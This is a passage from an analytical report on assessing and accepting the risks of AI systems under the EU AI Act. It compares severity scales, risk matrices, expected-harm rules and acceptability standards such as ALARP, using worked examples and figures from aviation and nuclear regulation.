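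The jury experiment in *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (1998) suggests that people may agree more on a short scale than on sums of money. Daniel Kahneman, David Schkade and Cass Sunstein asked about 900 people in Texas to judge cases in which a company's product had injured someone. The participants largely agreed on how outrageous the company's behaviour was and on how severely to punish it, rated from 0 to 6. But the punitive damages they set in dollars varied widely, because they translated the same degree of outrage into very different amounts.

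The experiment supports rating severity on a scale of a few levels instead of in euros. It doesn't show that assessors would agree on the severity of harms to privacy or equality, because all the victims in the cases had physical injuries. The participants also judged harm that had already happened, while assessors have to predict it in an impact assessment.

### Rating a recruitment tool twice

Suppose a town council uses software to screen 2,000 job applicants a year, of whom 600 are over 50. The older applicants are as well qualified as the younger ones, but the software shortlists 10% of the older group and 20% of the younger. If it shortlisted 20% of both groups, 120 older applicants would be shortlisted instead of 60, so 60 people a year lose an interview because of their age.

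The table shows illustrative ratings of this harm using Mantelero's two variables and the three groups of parameters from Malgieri and Santos. It covers two versions of the case, which differ in when the council discovers the problem.

| When the council finds out | Mantelero | Malgieri and Santos |
|---|---|---|
| After a year, when all the jobs are filled | Gravity high, effort high | Breach of law high, perception high, effects on lives medium |
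| Overall severity | High | High |
| After two weeks, in time to reconsider everyone the software rejected | Gravity medium, effort low | Breach of law high, perception medium, effects on lives low |
| Overall severity | Low to medium | Medium to high |

Both methods give a high rating if the council finds out about the problem after a year. If it finds out after two weeks, Mantelero's method gives a lower rating, because the council can correct the problem with little effort before anyone loses an interview. Malgieri and Santos rate the breach of law separately from its consequences. In one of their examples, a discriminatory hiring decision with reversible consequences may still be an irreversible breach of the EU's directive on equal treatment in employment, which covers age.

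The choice between the two ratings depends on whether unequal treatment is a harm in itself. The draft European risk management standard supports the higher rating because it counts even unnoticed interferences as harm. The lower rating has the advantage of rewarding the council for checking the software early.

Two assessors using the same method could also disagree. The directive lets employers justify some age-based differences in treatment, such as a maximum recruitment age for jobs that require long training. An assessor might conclude from this that the law treats age discrimination as less serious than other kinds, and rate the breach as medium. The perception rating is uncertain too, since rejected applicants may never learn that their age mattered. The council could consult an organisation that represents older workers, but its members may not react as the applicants would.

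### Many people or one group

The 60 applicants who lose an interview make up 3% of all applicants but 10% of the older ones. HUDERIA uses "exposure" to mean the share of a group that a system harms, and it directs assessors to look for groups with high exposure. An assessor who considered only the total number of people affected would miss that the harm is concentrated among older applicants.

The Danish Institute for Human Rights gives another example, which Malgieri and Santos quote. A digital product has three harmful effects, and each affects five people in every 100, making 15 harms in total. Fifteen people may suffer one harm each, or the same five people may suffer all three. If those five are all women who defend human rights, the pattern may be a sign of systematic persecution.

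Small harms can also accumulate for the same person. Suppose people apply for ten jobs, every employer's software behaves like the council's, and the results are independent. The chance of getting no interview is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, for a younger applicant and 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, for an older one. A rating based on a single rejection would leave this out, which is why HUDERIA asks assessors to consider cumulative effects and other systems with similar purposes.

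Moral philosophers have long disputed whether many small harms can outweigh one grave harm. In 1998 T. M. Scanlon imagined a technician at a television station, trapped and receiving painful electric shocks. The only way to free the technician at once is to interrupt a football match that millions of people are watching. Scanlon argued that the number of viewers makes no difference, because no single viewer has a complaint as strong as the technician's. By the same reasoning, mildly annoying a million users isn't worse than wrongly refusing one person asylum.

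This reasoning works less well for democracy. Misleading one voter hardly affects an election, and the harm arises only when a system misleads many. For human rights, HUDERIA suggests considering both grave effects on a few people and slight effects on many, but for democracy and the rule of law it emphasises widespread, long-lasting effects. Under the AI Act, the Commission must likewise take into account whether a harm could affect many people or fall disproportionately on a particular group when it decides whether to add uses to the high-risk list.

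Groups can also overlap. *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* (Lasek-Markey and Hogan, 2025) examines how well the AI Act's assessment deals with intersectionality, meaning disadvantage that arises from a combination of characteristics. If half of the council's older applicants are women, the 10% shortlisting rate could be an average of 18% for older men and 2% for older women. Older women would then account for 54 of the 60 lost interviews. To notice this, the council has to record, next to the severity rating, how many people are affected and what share of each group and subgroup they make up, because a rating of "high" would be the same whether or not nearly all the people affected were women.

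## Combining probability and severity into one judgement

An assessor rates the probability and severity of harm separately for each AI system, but an authority comparing two systems needs to know which poses the greater risk. The AI Act defines risk as "the combination" of the two but gives no rule for combining them. Gasiola and colleagues find that all three parts of the definition are ambiguous, and that the meaning of "combination" affects the result most.

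### Four rules

The most familiar rule is expected harm. The assessor multiplies the severity (s) of each possible outcome by its probability (p) and adds up the results:

expected harm = p₁ × s₁ + p₂ × s₂ + …

With a 30% chance of 1,000 units of harm and a 70% chance of none, the expected harm is 300 units. A risk matrix, such as the Safety Gate table, sorts probability and severity into bands and assigns a risk level to each pair of bands. Under a severity-first rule, an authority assesses severity first, sets aside every system below a threshold, and estimates probability only for the rest. A probability-first rule reverses the order.

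Two invented systems show how much the rules can differ. System A is a fitness app whose exercise plans have a 0.5 probability of giving a user a muscle strain within a year. A strain counts as 10 units of harm. System B is software that recommends drug doses and has a 0.00005 (1 in 20,000) probability of killing a patient within a year. A death counts as 100,000 units.

| Rule | System A (fitness app) | System B (drug doses) | Greater risk |
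|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.00005 × 100,000 = 5 | Equal |
| Safety Gate table, if a strain is severity 1 | Medium | High | B |
| Safety Gate table, if a strain is severity 2 | Serious | High | A |
| Severity first, threshold of 1,000 units | Set aside | Examined | B |
| Probability first, threshold of 1 in 100 | Examined | Set aside | A |

Either system can rank first in the matrix, depending on whether the assessor thinks a strained muscle needs only first aid. The order of the steps matters in the last two rows because the authority stops assessing a system once that system has been set aside. If the authority applied both thresholds to every system, the order would make no difference, and neither A nor B would pass.

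Gasiola and colleagues also describe a balancing analysis, which weighs expected harm against the system's benefits and the costs of regulating it. This helps an authority decide how much risk to accept, but the authority must still measure the risk first.

### Cox's criticism of risk matrices

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that a matrix can give the smaller of two risks the higher rating. Suppose a matrix measures probability and severity from 0 to 1 and splits each scale at 0.5. It rates a hazard as low if both values are below 0.5, medium if only one is above and high if both are. A hazard with a probability of 0.6 and a severity of 0.1 is rated medium, while one with 0.4 for both is rated low, even though multiplying probability by severity gives 0.06 for the first and 0.16 for the second.

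| Hazard | Probability | Severity | Rating | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.49 | 0.49 | Low | 0.2401 |
| Y | 0.51 | 0.05 | Medium | 0.0255 |

Hazard X has more than nine times the expected harm of hazard Y but gets the lower rating, because X falls just below the threshold on both the probability and severity scales, while Y is just above it on one of them.

Such reversals are most common when severe harms are rare and mild harms frequent. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) explains Cox's example, in which a hazard's frequency equals a constant minus its severity. If the constant is 0.75, every hazard that the two-by-two matrix rates as medium has an expected harm below 0.125, and every hazard it rates as low has an expected harm between 0.125 and 0.141. The matrix therefore gets every comparison between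 a medium and a low hazard wrong, while a coin toss would get half of them right. Vatanpour and colleagues expect this pattern in many real cases, because risk management has already made the most serious accidents rare. A chatbot that often makes small mistakes and very occasionally contributes to a death also fits this pattern.

Cox also argues that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%, because many different risks share a rating. It is a poor guide to spending as well. In the two-by-two matrix, a safeguard that cuts a probability from 0.51 to 0.49 lowers the rating, but one that cuts it from 0.99 to 0.51 does not.

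A risk matrix can avoid the worst errors only if at least one level separates its top and bottom categories. The blog post *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (Eight to Late, 2009) sets out Cox's minimum requirement that every hazard in the top category must have a higher expected harm than every hazard in the bottom one. Points of equal expected harm lie on a downward-sloping curve, because probability must fall as severity rises to keep expected harm the same, but the borders between cells are horizontal or vertical. If a top cell and a bottom cell share an edge, a curve through that edge leaves part of the bottom cell above it and part of the top cell below it, so some hazards in the bottom cell have a higher expected harm than some in the top cell.

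In the Safety Gate table, no "serious" cell shares an edge with a "low" one, but the ratings still depend on an unstated assumption about how much worse some harms are than others. The table rates a severity 2 injury with a probability just over 1 in 100 as serious, and a death with a probability just under 1 in a million as low. This order agrees with expected harm only if a death is less than about 10,000 times as bad as the injury, which is plausible for a broken wrist. But the scale has no level above death, so an AI failure that could kill thousands of people at once would get the same severity as one that could kill a single patient.

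### The defence of matrices and later tests

Supporters of matrices make modest claims for them. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, accepts that they have many limitations but finds them effective for getting timely results in a workshop. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* recommends them as a screening tool for deciding which issues to treat first. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026) calls them simple but valuable when the risks are known, which is a significant condition for AI.

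A stronger defence of risk matrices is that assessors often can't calculate expected harm, the standard Cox uses to identify rating errors. The calculation requires severities that can be multiplied. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021), itself a critique of matrices, notes that multiplying probability by impact gives coherent results with ratio scales, on which 10 is twice as bad as 5. Most methods, however, rate harm to fundamental rights on ordinal scales. A matrix may still be wrong when expected harm can't be calculated, but its critics then have no better ranking to offer.

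Vatanpour and colleagues tested Cox's concern on 12 infections that people could catch from donated blood in Canada. Severity and frequency had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), as in Cox's example, yet every infection the matrix rated as medium had a higher calculated risk than every infection it rated as low. The matrix misordered risks only when the researchers added invented data points to fill gaps. However, its low category grouped risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. They concluded that matrices should inform decisions without determining them.

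Their data also show how much expected harm depends on the severity scale. They gave HIV, which one donor in a million carried, a severity of 100,000, and Epstein–Barr virus, which 90% of donors carried, a severity of 100. The expected harm was therefore 0.1 for HIV and 90 for Epstein–Barr. If they had set the severity of HIV at 100 million, HIV would have come first with 100, so the matrix passed the test partly because of the severity they chose.

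*How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online studies with a total of 2,699 participants. In the first, people who saw a standard matrix correctly answered an average of 7.6 of 18 questions comparing risks, and people who read a short text answered 7.2, a difference that was not statistically significant. The categories in these studies rose fivefold at each step, but the standard labels ran from 1 to 5. When the second study used the labels 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead, the average score rose from 7.6 to 10.4. An authority could adopt such labels at almost no cost. However, the participants were members of the public reading finished ratings, so the studies can't show whether trained assessors put hazards in the right cells.

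In *Comparing Traditional and Graphical Risk Matrices*, Kutej, Rass and Alexandrowicz (2025) asked healthcare staff to rate the same scenarios with an ordinary matrix and with a graphical method that shows uncertainty as an interval on each scale. The two methods gave systematically different results, especially for probability, so the choice of method can affect a rating even when the scenario stays the same. The study doesn't establish which ratings were better, because nobody knew the true risks.

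Weather forecasters have a fix for one fault of risk matrices, which can miss a threat when its probability is split among severity categories. In *Warnings based on risk matrices*, Taggart and Wilke (2025) compare two forecasts under a rule that issues a warning when any category reaches 10%. One forecast gives a 9% chance each of moderate, severe and extreme weather, and produces no warning. The other gives an 11% chance of moderate weather and no chance of anything worse, and produces a yellow warning. The first forecast is clearly more threatening, with a 27% chance of at least moderate weather. Taggart and Wilke therefore use overlapping categories, "moderate or worse" and "severe or worse", so that the 27% counts. An AI provider whose system can fail in several ways could do the same by estimating the probability of "a level 2 harm or worse". Taggart and Wilke also score forecasts against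 what later happens, with a formula that gives forecasters the best expected score when they report what they believe. Authorities could score providers' estimates the same way, at least for harms that occur often enough to be counted.

### When extreme outcomes dominate the sum

Expected harm avoids the problems of bands, but it is hard to measure when the harm is rare and severe. Suppose researchers follow 10,000 users each of systems A and B for a year. The average harm from the fitness app will almost certainly be between 4.8 and 5.2 units per user, close to the true figure of 5. For the dosing software, there is a 61% chance that nobody dies and the observed average is zero. If one patient dies, the average is 10 units, and each further death adds another 10, so the study cannot produce the true figure of 5.

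Replacing zero with a cautious estimate doesn't solve the problem. After 10,000 patients without a death, the 95% upper bound on the probability of death is about 3 in 10,000. That gives an expected harm of 30 units, which is six times too high, and the assessor can defend any figure between 0 and 30.

Combining probability and severity is harder when a system could cause harms of many sizes. Suppose the possible harms range from 10 to 1 million units, each ten times as severe as the one before, and the mildest has a probability of 0.1. The expected harm then depends on how quickly probability falls as severity rises.

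| Each tenfold rise in severity makes the outcome | Probability of the worst outcome | Expected harm | Share from the worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 times less likely | 1 in 32 million | 2.0 | 2% |
| 10 times less likely | 1 in 1 million | 6.0 | 17% |
| 5 times less likely | 1 in 31,250 | 63.0 | 51% |

An assessor can measure how often mild outcomes occur but has to guess how fast the probability falls for more severe ones. In the last row, more than half of the total comes from an outcome that tests would probably never produce. If the assessor added an outcome of 10 million units, the total would double to 127. In the first row, the same addition would barely change the total. When probability falls more slowly than severity rises, the result depends mainly on where the assessor stops listing outcomes.

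An assessor can report expected harm with and without extreme outcomes, and state the probability assumed for each, because leaving those outcomes out would make the figure stable but misleading. A reader who sees "2 units from common harms, and between 0 and 60 from a possible disaster" learns more than one who sees a single average. Gasiola and colleagues identify the opposite problem, a "blind spot" that arises when an assessor trusts a very low probability. Multiplying that probability by severity gives a small product even when the harm would be terrible, so the system may count as minimal risk.

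### Whether the AI Act puts severity first

Gasiola and colleagues argue that the AI Act considers severity before probability. The Act treats some effects on fundamental rights as unacceptable whatever their probability, even though the expected harm is low when a grave harm is extremely improbable. Article 5 bans the police from using real-time remote biometric identification, such as live face recognition, in public places, with listed exceptions. The high-risk uses in Annex III all have potentially severe effects. Probability matters only afterwards, when a provider relies on the exemption in Article 6(3) for systems that pose no significant risk.

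A low probability produces a low expected harm only if the assessor doesn't set the severity high enough to outweigh it. An assessor who assigns an enormous severity to violating the core of a right can therefore justify a ban even when a violation is very unlikely. In practice, a rule that puts severity first may ban the same things as an expected-harm rule with a steep enough severity scale.

Live face recognition is also a poor example of an improbable harm. Cameras scanning a square check the face of everyone who walks through it, so the interference with their privacy is almost certain, and an expected-harm rule could support the same ban. Severity doesn't explain the exceptions in Article 5 either. Employers may use emotion recognition on their staff only for medical or safety reasons, although the software reveals as much about an employee when used for those reasons as for any other.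 Gasiola and colleagues attribute this to balancing harm against purpose, so severity doesn't decide the matter alone. Article 5 does mention probability in places. For example, its ban on systems that exploit vulnerable people covers a system that "causes or is reasonably likely to cause" significant harm. Gasiola and colleagues read this as considering probability after severity, but the phrase is consistent with either order.

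The drafting history of Annex III suggests a joint judgement of probability and severity. Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Assessment*, quote a draft recital that classifies systems as high-risk "taking into account both the severity of the possible harm and its probability". A draft of Article 7 likewise let the Commission add a use to the list only if its risk matched that of listed uses in severity and probability. Severity alone also does not predict which uses are listed. A chatbot that encourages a user's suicide causes as grave a harm as any listed system, but ordinary chatbots only have to meet transparency requirements.

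Article 6(3) is the best evidence for the severity-first reading, since a listed system is presumed high-risk and its provider has to argue that it isn't. However, a legislature concerned with expected harm might choose the same sequence to save money, because it can judge severity from the type of use but would have to test each product to learn the probability. The reading by Gasiola and colleagues therefore describes the order of the Act's steps well but leaves open how much weight each factor carries. For a provider's own assessment under Article 9, the Act doesn't even prescribe an order.

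### A method adapted from climate science

Novelli and colleagues object that the Act assigns risk levels by broad field of use and ignores the circumstances of a particular system. They propose a method based on the risk framework of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science. This framework divides risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability, as in the earlier earthquake example. Researchers later added a fourth component, response, which covers the measures already in place to limit the damage.

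One of their cases is software that courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend.

| Component | In this case | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Outdated or incomplete training data, and a model whose workings are opaque | Probability and severity |
| Exposure | Defendants, and principles such as equality and the right to a defence | Severity |
| Vulnerability | Defendants' poverty or ethnicity, and judges who don't understand the software's limits | Severity |
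| Response | Data-quality standards, checks for bias, and rules against using postcodes | Probability |

The components can reinforce one another. If lawyers can't see how the software reached its prediction, they may miss errors that come from poor data. Those errors may then keep inflating scores for one ethnic group, and do the most damage where that group already faces discrimination.

The assessor then looks up the result in a matrix with five levels of severity and five bands of probability, each 20 percentage points wide. Suppose the harm is an unjustly long detention, which the assessor rates as "serious", the second-highest level, with a probability of 0.45. In the matrix, this is a high risk. If bias checks reduce the probability to 0.19, the risk becomes minimal, and the Act imposes no obligations at that level, even though nearly one defendant in five still suffers the harm. At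 0.21, the risk would go straight back to high. A matrix whose lowest band reaches 20% is too coarse for most AI harms, because it would give the dosing software the same rating whether it killed one patient in 20,000 or one in six.

In a second stage, Novelli and colleagues check whether the resulting category is proportionate. They use a simplified formula from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy:

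W = (I × a) / (C × b)

I measures how strongly the rules for that category interfere with the system's purpose, here public safety. C measures how important it is to protect a competing principle, here that courts punish people only for what they are to blame for. The general weights of the two principles are a and b. A ban scores 16 for interference, and the rules for high-risk systems score 4. Novelli and colleagues consider the rules proportionate if the result is between 1 and 4, too strict if it is above 4, and too lenient if it is below 1.

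The draft Act they worked from banned such software, so they set I at 16 and the other three values at 4:

W = (16 × 4) / (4 × 4) = 4

The ban is just within the range, but so is treating the software as high-risk, which scores (4 × 4) / (4 × 4) = 1. With these scores, the formula allows both of the options the legislature had to choose between, a ban and permission under conditions. If the assessor rated C as 2 instead of 4, the ban would score 8 and be disproportionate. Novelli and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can fix binding numerical values for fundamental rights in advance. The first stage of their method is more useful, because the assessor must explain why the same software may be more dangerous in one court than in another.

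### Choosing the convenient rule

A provider that assesses its own system can make all these choices in its own favour. Gasiola and colleagues' warning about "risk hacking" applies to the rule for combining probability and severity as well as to the meaning of probability. Without falsifying any numbers, the fitness app's provider could set its system aside by putting severity first, and the dosing software's provider could do the same by putting probability first.

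A provider can also exploit the bands of a matrix by splitting one scenario into several. If the dosing software had a 1 in 8,000 probability of a fatal overdose, the Safety Gate table would rate it as a serious risk. Splitting the scenario into morning and evening overdoses gives two scenarios with a probability of 1 in 16,000 each, and both are only high risks. Since the worst single scenario sets the overall level, the product's rating falls. Measuring the probability of any fatal overdose would prevent this, and is similar to how the overlapping weather categories work.

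Gasiola and colleagues expect that if providers and deployers choose the method, systems could end up in too low a class and so carry fewer obligations. An authority could prevent much of this by fixing the rule, the thresholds and the severity scale before providers have any results. But every fixed rule suits some systems badly. Assessors using a severity-first rule would never examine the fitness app, however many people it injured, while those using a probability-first rule would overlook the dosing software until patients had died.

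Alternatively, the authority could require results under all four rules. This would add little work for a provider that already has both estimates, but providers could no longer skip estimating probability by using a severity-first rule. If a system was rated low-risk under only one rule, the authority could ask the provider why it had relied on that rule.

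## Deciding how much risk is acceptable

A provider can't tell from a risk level when it may stop reducing the risk. Article 9 of the AI Act allows a high-risk system onto the market only if its residual risk "is judged to be acceptable", but the Act doesn't define "acceptable". Engineers and lawyers use four main standards to decide what is acceptable, and the choice of standard can determine whether a provider pays for a safeguard.

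### Four standards and one safeguard

Suppose a company expects its scan-reading software to cause €3 million of harm by missing tumours. A second model that rechecks every cleared scan would cost €2 million and prevent an estimated €1 million of that harm.

| Standard | Question | Must the company buy the safeguard? |
|---|---|---|
| As far as possible | Can anything still reduce the risk? | Yes, whatever it costs |
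| As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) | Is the cost grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk? | Yes if the risk is high, perhaps not if it is low |
| Cost-benefit analysis | Does the safeguard prevent more harm than it costs? | No |
| Weighing risk against usefulness | Does the system do enough good to justify the risk that remains? | It depends on how much the software helps patients |

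ALARP comes from British safety law. In 1949 an English court held that a mine owner could refuse a precaution only if its cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk. No fixed ratio defines "grossly". At the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) suggested that costs could exceed benefits by a factor of about 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. The scan-reading safeguard costs twice what it saves, so it is borderline if the risk to patients is low and clearly required if the risk is high.

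Weighing risk against usefulness means comparing the whole product's harm with its benefit. If earlier treatment is worth €50 million to patients, €3 million of harm is acceptable even without the safeguard. If earlier treatment is worth only €2.5 million, the software is acceptable only with the safeguard, which reduces the harm to €2 million. The company would then have to buy a safeguard that fails the cost-benefit test or withdraw the software.

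The cost-benefit result also depends on how the company divides up the safeguard. Rechecking only the scans of older patients might cost €400,000 and prevent €800,000 of harm, while extending the check to everyone else might cost another €1.6 million and prevent another €200,000. The partial check would then be worth buying even though the full check would not. A company that assesses only the full check could avoid paying even for the partial one. Economists therefore compare the cost and benefit of each additional step.

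All these calculations rely on the estimate of €1 million, which could easily be wrong by a factor of three when the harm is rare. If the safeguard prevents €3 million of harm, the cost-benefit answer changes from no to yes. ALARP requires the company to spend more than the estimated benefit, so it leaves some margin for underestimating the risk.

### From "as far as possible" to "technically feasible"

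The Commission's 2021 proposal contained the strictest standard, requiring providers to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible through adequate design and development". In *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) trace the wording to EU medical device law, which adds that reducing a risk must not worsen the balance between benefit and risk. A manufacturer therefore needn't make an electrosurgical unit safer by cutting its power until it no longer works. The AI proposal left out that qualification.

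The strict version had already caused trouble for medical devices. In 2010 the Commission objected that ISO 14971 treated "as far as possible" much like ALARP, and ISO later clarified that European manufacturers had to reduce every risk without regard to economic considerations. The bodies that certify devices said they were unsure when risk had been reduced enough. Some consultants told clients to keep their cost calculations in a separate document. Certifiers now accept "state of the art" measures as evidence that a manufacturer has done everything possible. Fraser and Bello y Villarino think this means little more than current good practice in the industry, so in effect the industry sets how much safety is enough.

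Parliament and the Council both tried to soften the proposal. The Council's main change, now Article 9(3), limits Article 9 to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce. Parliament's changes went further, but the final text (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) includes only some of them.

| | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual risk | "judged acceptable" | "reasonably judged to be acceptable" | "judged to be acceptable" |
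| Reducing risk through design | "as far as possible" | "as far as technically feasible" | "in as far as technically feasible" |
| Experts and outside stakeholders | Not mentioned | Involved when relevant | Not mentioned in Article 9 |
| Weighing measures against the system's benefits | Not mentioned | Included | Not mentioned |

The involvement of experts and stakeholders moved to recital 65. Recitals help courts interpret a law but impose no duties of their own.

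### Rival readings

Read literally, Article 9(5) would require the company to buy a second model that rechecks scans, because such a model is clearly feasible. But other parts of Article 9 call for "appropriate and targeted" measures and for "an appropriate balance" in implementing them, which would make little sense if cost were irrelevant.

Supporters of an economic reading conclude that the legislature deliberately gave up "as far as possible". In their view, "technically feasible" only tells providers to deal with risks in the design before turning to warnings and training. They propose a test in two steps:

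1. The provider adds safeguards as long as each one prevents more harm than it costs. The cost includes any loss of usefulness.
2. The provider weighs the remaining risk against the good that the system does for society.

A cheap safeguard can fail the first step if its side effects are costly. Suppose a filter costs €200,000 and prevents €1 million of harm, but sends so many scans back for manual reading that delays cost other patients €900,000. Its full cost is €1.1 million, more than the harm it prevents, so the provider leaves it out. The second step would allow more residual risk in a medical device than in an AI system for recreational boats.

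Supporters of this test argue that stricter rules would waste money and hold back useful products. They give the same reason for limiting the search for hazards.

Other legal scholars doubt that the Act lets providers count benefits at all. Prainsack and Forgó (2024), in *New AI regulation in the EU seeks to reduce risk*, criticise it for considering risk without benefits, which they think could hinder new technology and still fail to protect the public. The omission matters when a neural network that nobody can interpret finds more tumours than a transparent model. Medical device law lets a manufacturer justify the opacity by the better results, but Article 9 has no such clause. Some of these scholars regard the gap as a defect and want guidelines and technical standards to fill it.

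Fraser and Bello y Villarino, writing before the final negotiations, preferred Parliament's version. They interpret "reasonable" through the law of negligence, which considers the likelihood and severity of harm, the cost of a precaution, and how much it would reduce the activity's usefulness. For example, a speed limit of five kilometres an hour would save lives but make cars almost useless. However, they give risk more weight than cost. They want providers to resolve uncertainty in favour of caution, and suggest keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) as a compromise. They think ALARP suits AI because the spending it requires can rise faster than the risk, and some AI harms are very unlikely but extremely grave. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* also combines precaution with proportionality.

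The drafting history makes it hard to argue that cost is irrelevant, since the legislature removed the words that had excluded it for medical devices. It also weakens the economic reading, because Parliament proposed both "reasonably" and an explicit comparison with benefits, and neither became part of Article 9(5). ALARP fits the final text best because it takes cost into account but still gives "technically feasible" some force, by requiring some safeguards whose costs exceed their benefits. Courts don't have to adopt ALARP, though, because the Act doesn't mention it.

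### Rights without a price

Comparing harms with costs requires putting a value on each harm, but many harms to fundamental rights have no agreed price. Supporters of the economic reading accept this and add qualitative safeguards. Under their approach, the provider quantifies as many risks as it can, using several measures chosen in advance, and describes the rest in words. It also records where reducing one risk increases another. The provider's governing body then makes the decision and documents its reasons.

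Calculation alone can't determine how much risk is acceptable. To check recruitment software for ethnic bias, for example, a provider may have to collect data about applicants' ethnicity, which intrudes on their privacy. There is no common scale for comparing the two harms, so someone has to choose between them. Using several measures of bias makes it harder to report only the one on which the software looks fair, a practice similar to the "risk hacking" that Gasiola and colleagues describe. But a duty to explain a decision doesn't limit what the company may decide, so a board could still accept that older applicants get half as many interviews, as long as it documented its reasons.

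### Reviewing the decision or the outcome

After an accident, people tend to overestimate how predictable it was, and they judge a decision more harshly if it turned out badly. A judge who knows that a patient died may therefore think that any competent provider would have foreseen the death.

Company law addresses this problem with the business judgment rule. When a business decision goes wrong, the court asks whether the directors acted in good faith and on sufficient information, but does not review the merits of the decision. If the rule were applied to Article 9, judges would examine the provider's records to see which measures it chose and why, what evidence it gathered, and whether the right people in the company saw that evidence.

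One objection is that directors take risks on behalf of shareholders, who share in the profits and can replace them, while patients and job applicants can do neither. Supporters accept this but reply that hindsight distorts a judge's view in both cases. Their reply is convincing when a judge is reviewing a provider's estimate of risk. If the provider had good evidence that its software would harm one patient in 100,000, a single death doesn't prove the estimate wrong. The reply is much weaker when the judge is reviewing how much risk the provider chose to accept. If the provider had decided in advance that harming one patient in 100 was acceptable, a judge needs no hindsight to find that figure too high. Courts could therefore defer to a provider's careful estimate of risk without deferring to its decision about how much risk is acceptable.

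### What the draft European standard requires

CEN-CENELEC's draft risk management standard, prEN 18228, where many providers will look for a limit on acceptable risk, requires them "to establish objective criteria for risk acceptability but does not specify acceptable risk levels". ISO 14971 has almost the same sentence, so medical device manufacturers have set their own criteria for years.

The draft has separate procedures for setting criteria for individual residual risks and for the overall residual risk. The provider of the scan-reading software might accept any single hazard that seriously harms fewer than one patient in 100,000, and set an overall limit of one in 20,000. If it finds ten separate hazards, each with a probability of one in 120,000, every hazard is acceptable individually, but together they harm about one patient in 12,000, which exceeds the overall limit. A provider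 that checked only individual hazards would miss this, and so would a Safety Gate assessor.

According to *Risk Management for High‑risk AI Systems* (2026), an article from the German electrical engineering association VDE, when a risk exceeds the criteria, the provider first changes the design, then adds protective measures, and relies on instructions and training only as a last resort. If the overall residual risk is still unacceptable, the provider must not put the system on the market.

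"Objective" criteria let others check whether a product meets them, but they don't ensure that the limit is appropriate. One provider could set its limit at one in 1,000 and a competitor at one in a million, and both criteria would be objective. The draft tells providers to take into account the state of the art, which it defines partly as generally accepted good practice in technology. That may rule out a limit far looser than competitors use, but it helps little when the product is a new kind or the whole industry is careless. An annex covers acceptability criteria for interference with fundamental rights, but it is informative, meaning it offers guidance without adding requirements.

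Article 9(8) of the Act partly prevents providers from setting limits to fit their results. Providers must test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined beforehand, so a company whose software misses 3% of tumours can't then declare 3% acceptable. However, it can still choose a lenient threshold before the test.

CEN-CENELEC has scheduled publication for 30 March 2027, about eight months before the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems apply. In May 2026 the Commission consulted on guidelines about which systems are high-risk. Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reports that guidelines on the obligations will follow. Those later guidelines could narrow the range of defensible limits.

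### Who decides, and who bears the risk

For now the provider decides how much risk is acceptable, and it has a financial interest in the decision. The company in the example saves €2 million by leaving out the safeguard, while the patients bear the extra €1 million of harm.

Standards committees have a weak claim to decide how much discrimination or loss of privacy a society should tolerate. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* explains that harmonised standards are supposed to remain technical and leave political judgements to others. Fraser and Bello y Villarino add that the committees consist mainly of industry insiders with little experience of human rights. Civil society groups often lack the money to take part, and eligibility rules exclude some of them.

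The people affected have some influence. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) shows that trade unions are following the draft, which explicitly considers the needs of vulnerable people. But considering people's needs is different from asking them what they would accept. Mantelero (2025) notes that the legislature moved away from an approach centred on societal acceptability, meaning whether a system fits the values of the communities where it will operate. Article 9 gives patients and applicants no right to comment on a provider's criteria. The Act lets them complain to a market surveillance authority, but usually only once the system is in use, and only if they know that it affected them.

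Fraser and Bello y Villarino recommend consulting affected groups and having a public regulator guide decisions about acceptable risk. The regulator could, for example, publish acceptable ranges for common uses such as recruitment and diagnosis, without approving every product. A company would then have to justify any limit outside the range.

### Numerical limits in aviation and nuclear power

Aviation regulators have published such figures for decades. European and US guidance for large aircraft says that any failure condition that could be catastrophic should have an average probability below one in a billion per flight hour. The regulators started from accident records, which showed about one serious accident per million flight hours. About a tenth of these accidents came from failures in the aircraft's systems. Assuming that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure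 conditions, they divided the total among them:

1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

The figure of 100 was a convenient assumption, but anyone can see it and dispute it. The calculation also links the limit for each failure to a limit for the whole aircraft. prEN 18228 leaves providers to work out the equivalent link between individual and overall limits themselves.

Nuclear regulators compared the risk from power stations with risks that people already faced. After the Sizewell B inquiry recommended publishing guidance on tolerable risk, Britain's Health and Safety Executive issued figures in 1988 and revised them in 1992. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted safety goals in 1986.

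| Who bears the risk | Yearly probability of death | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear workers in Britain | 1 in 1,000 at most | Roughly the risk in the most dangerous occupations |
| Members of the public in Britain | 1 in 10,000 at most | A tenth of the workers' limit, and close to the risk of dying on the roads at the time |
| Anyone in Britain | Below 1 in 1 million is broadly acceptable | Very small next to the ordinary risks of life |
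| People living near a US reactor | About 1 in 2 million from a sudden accident, as a goal | A thousandth of the risk of death from all other accidents |

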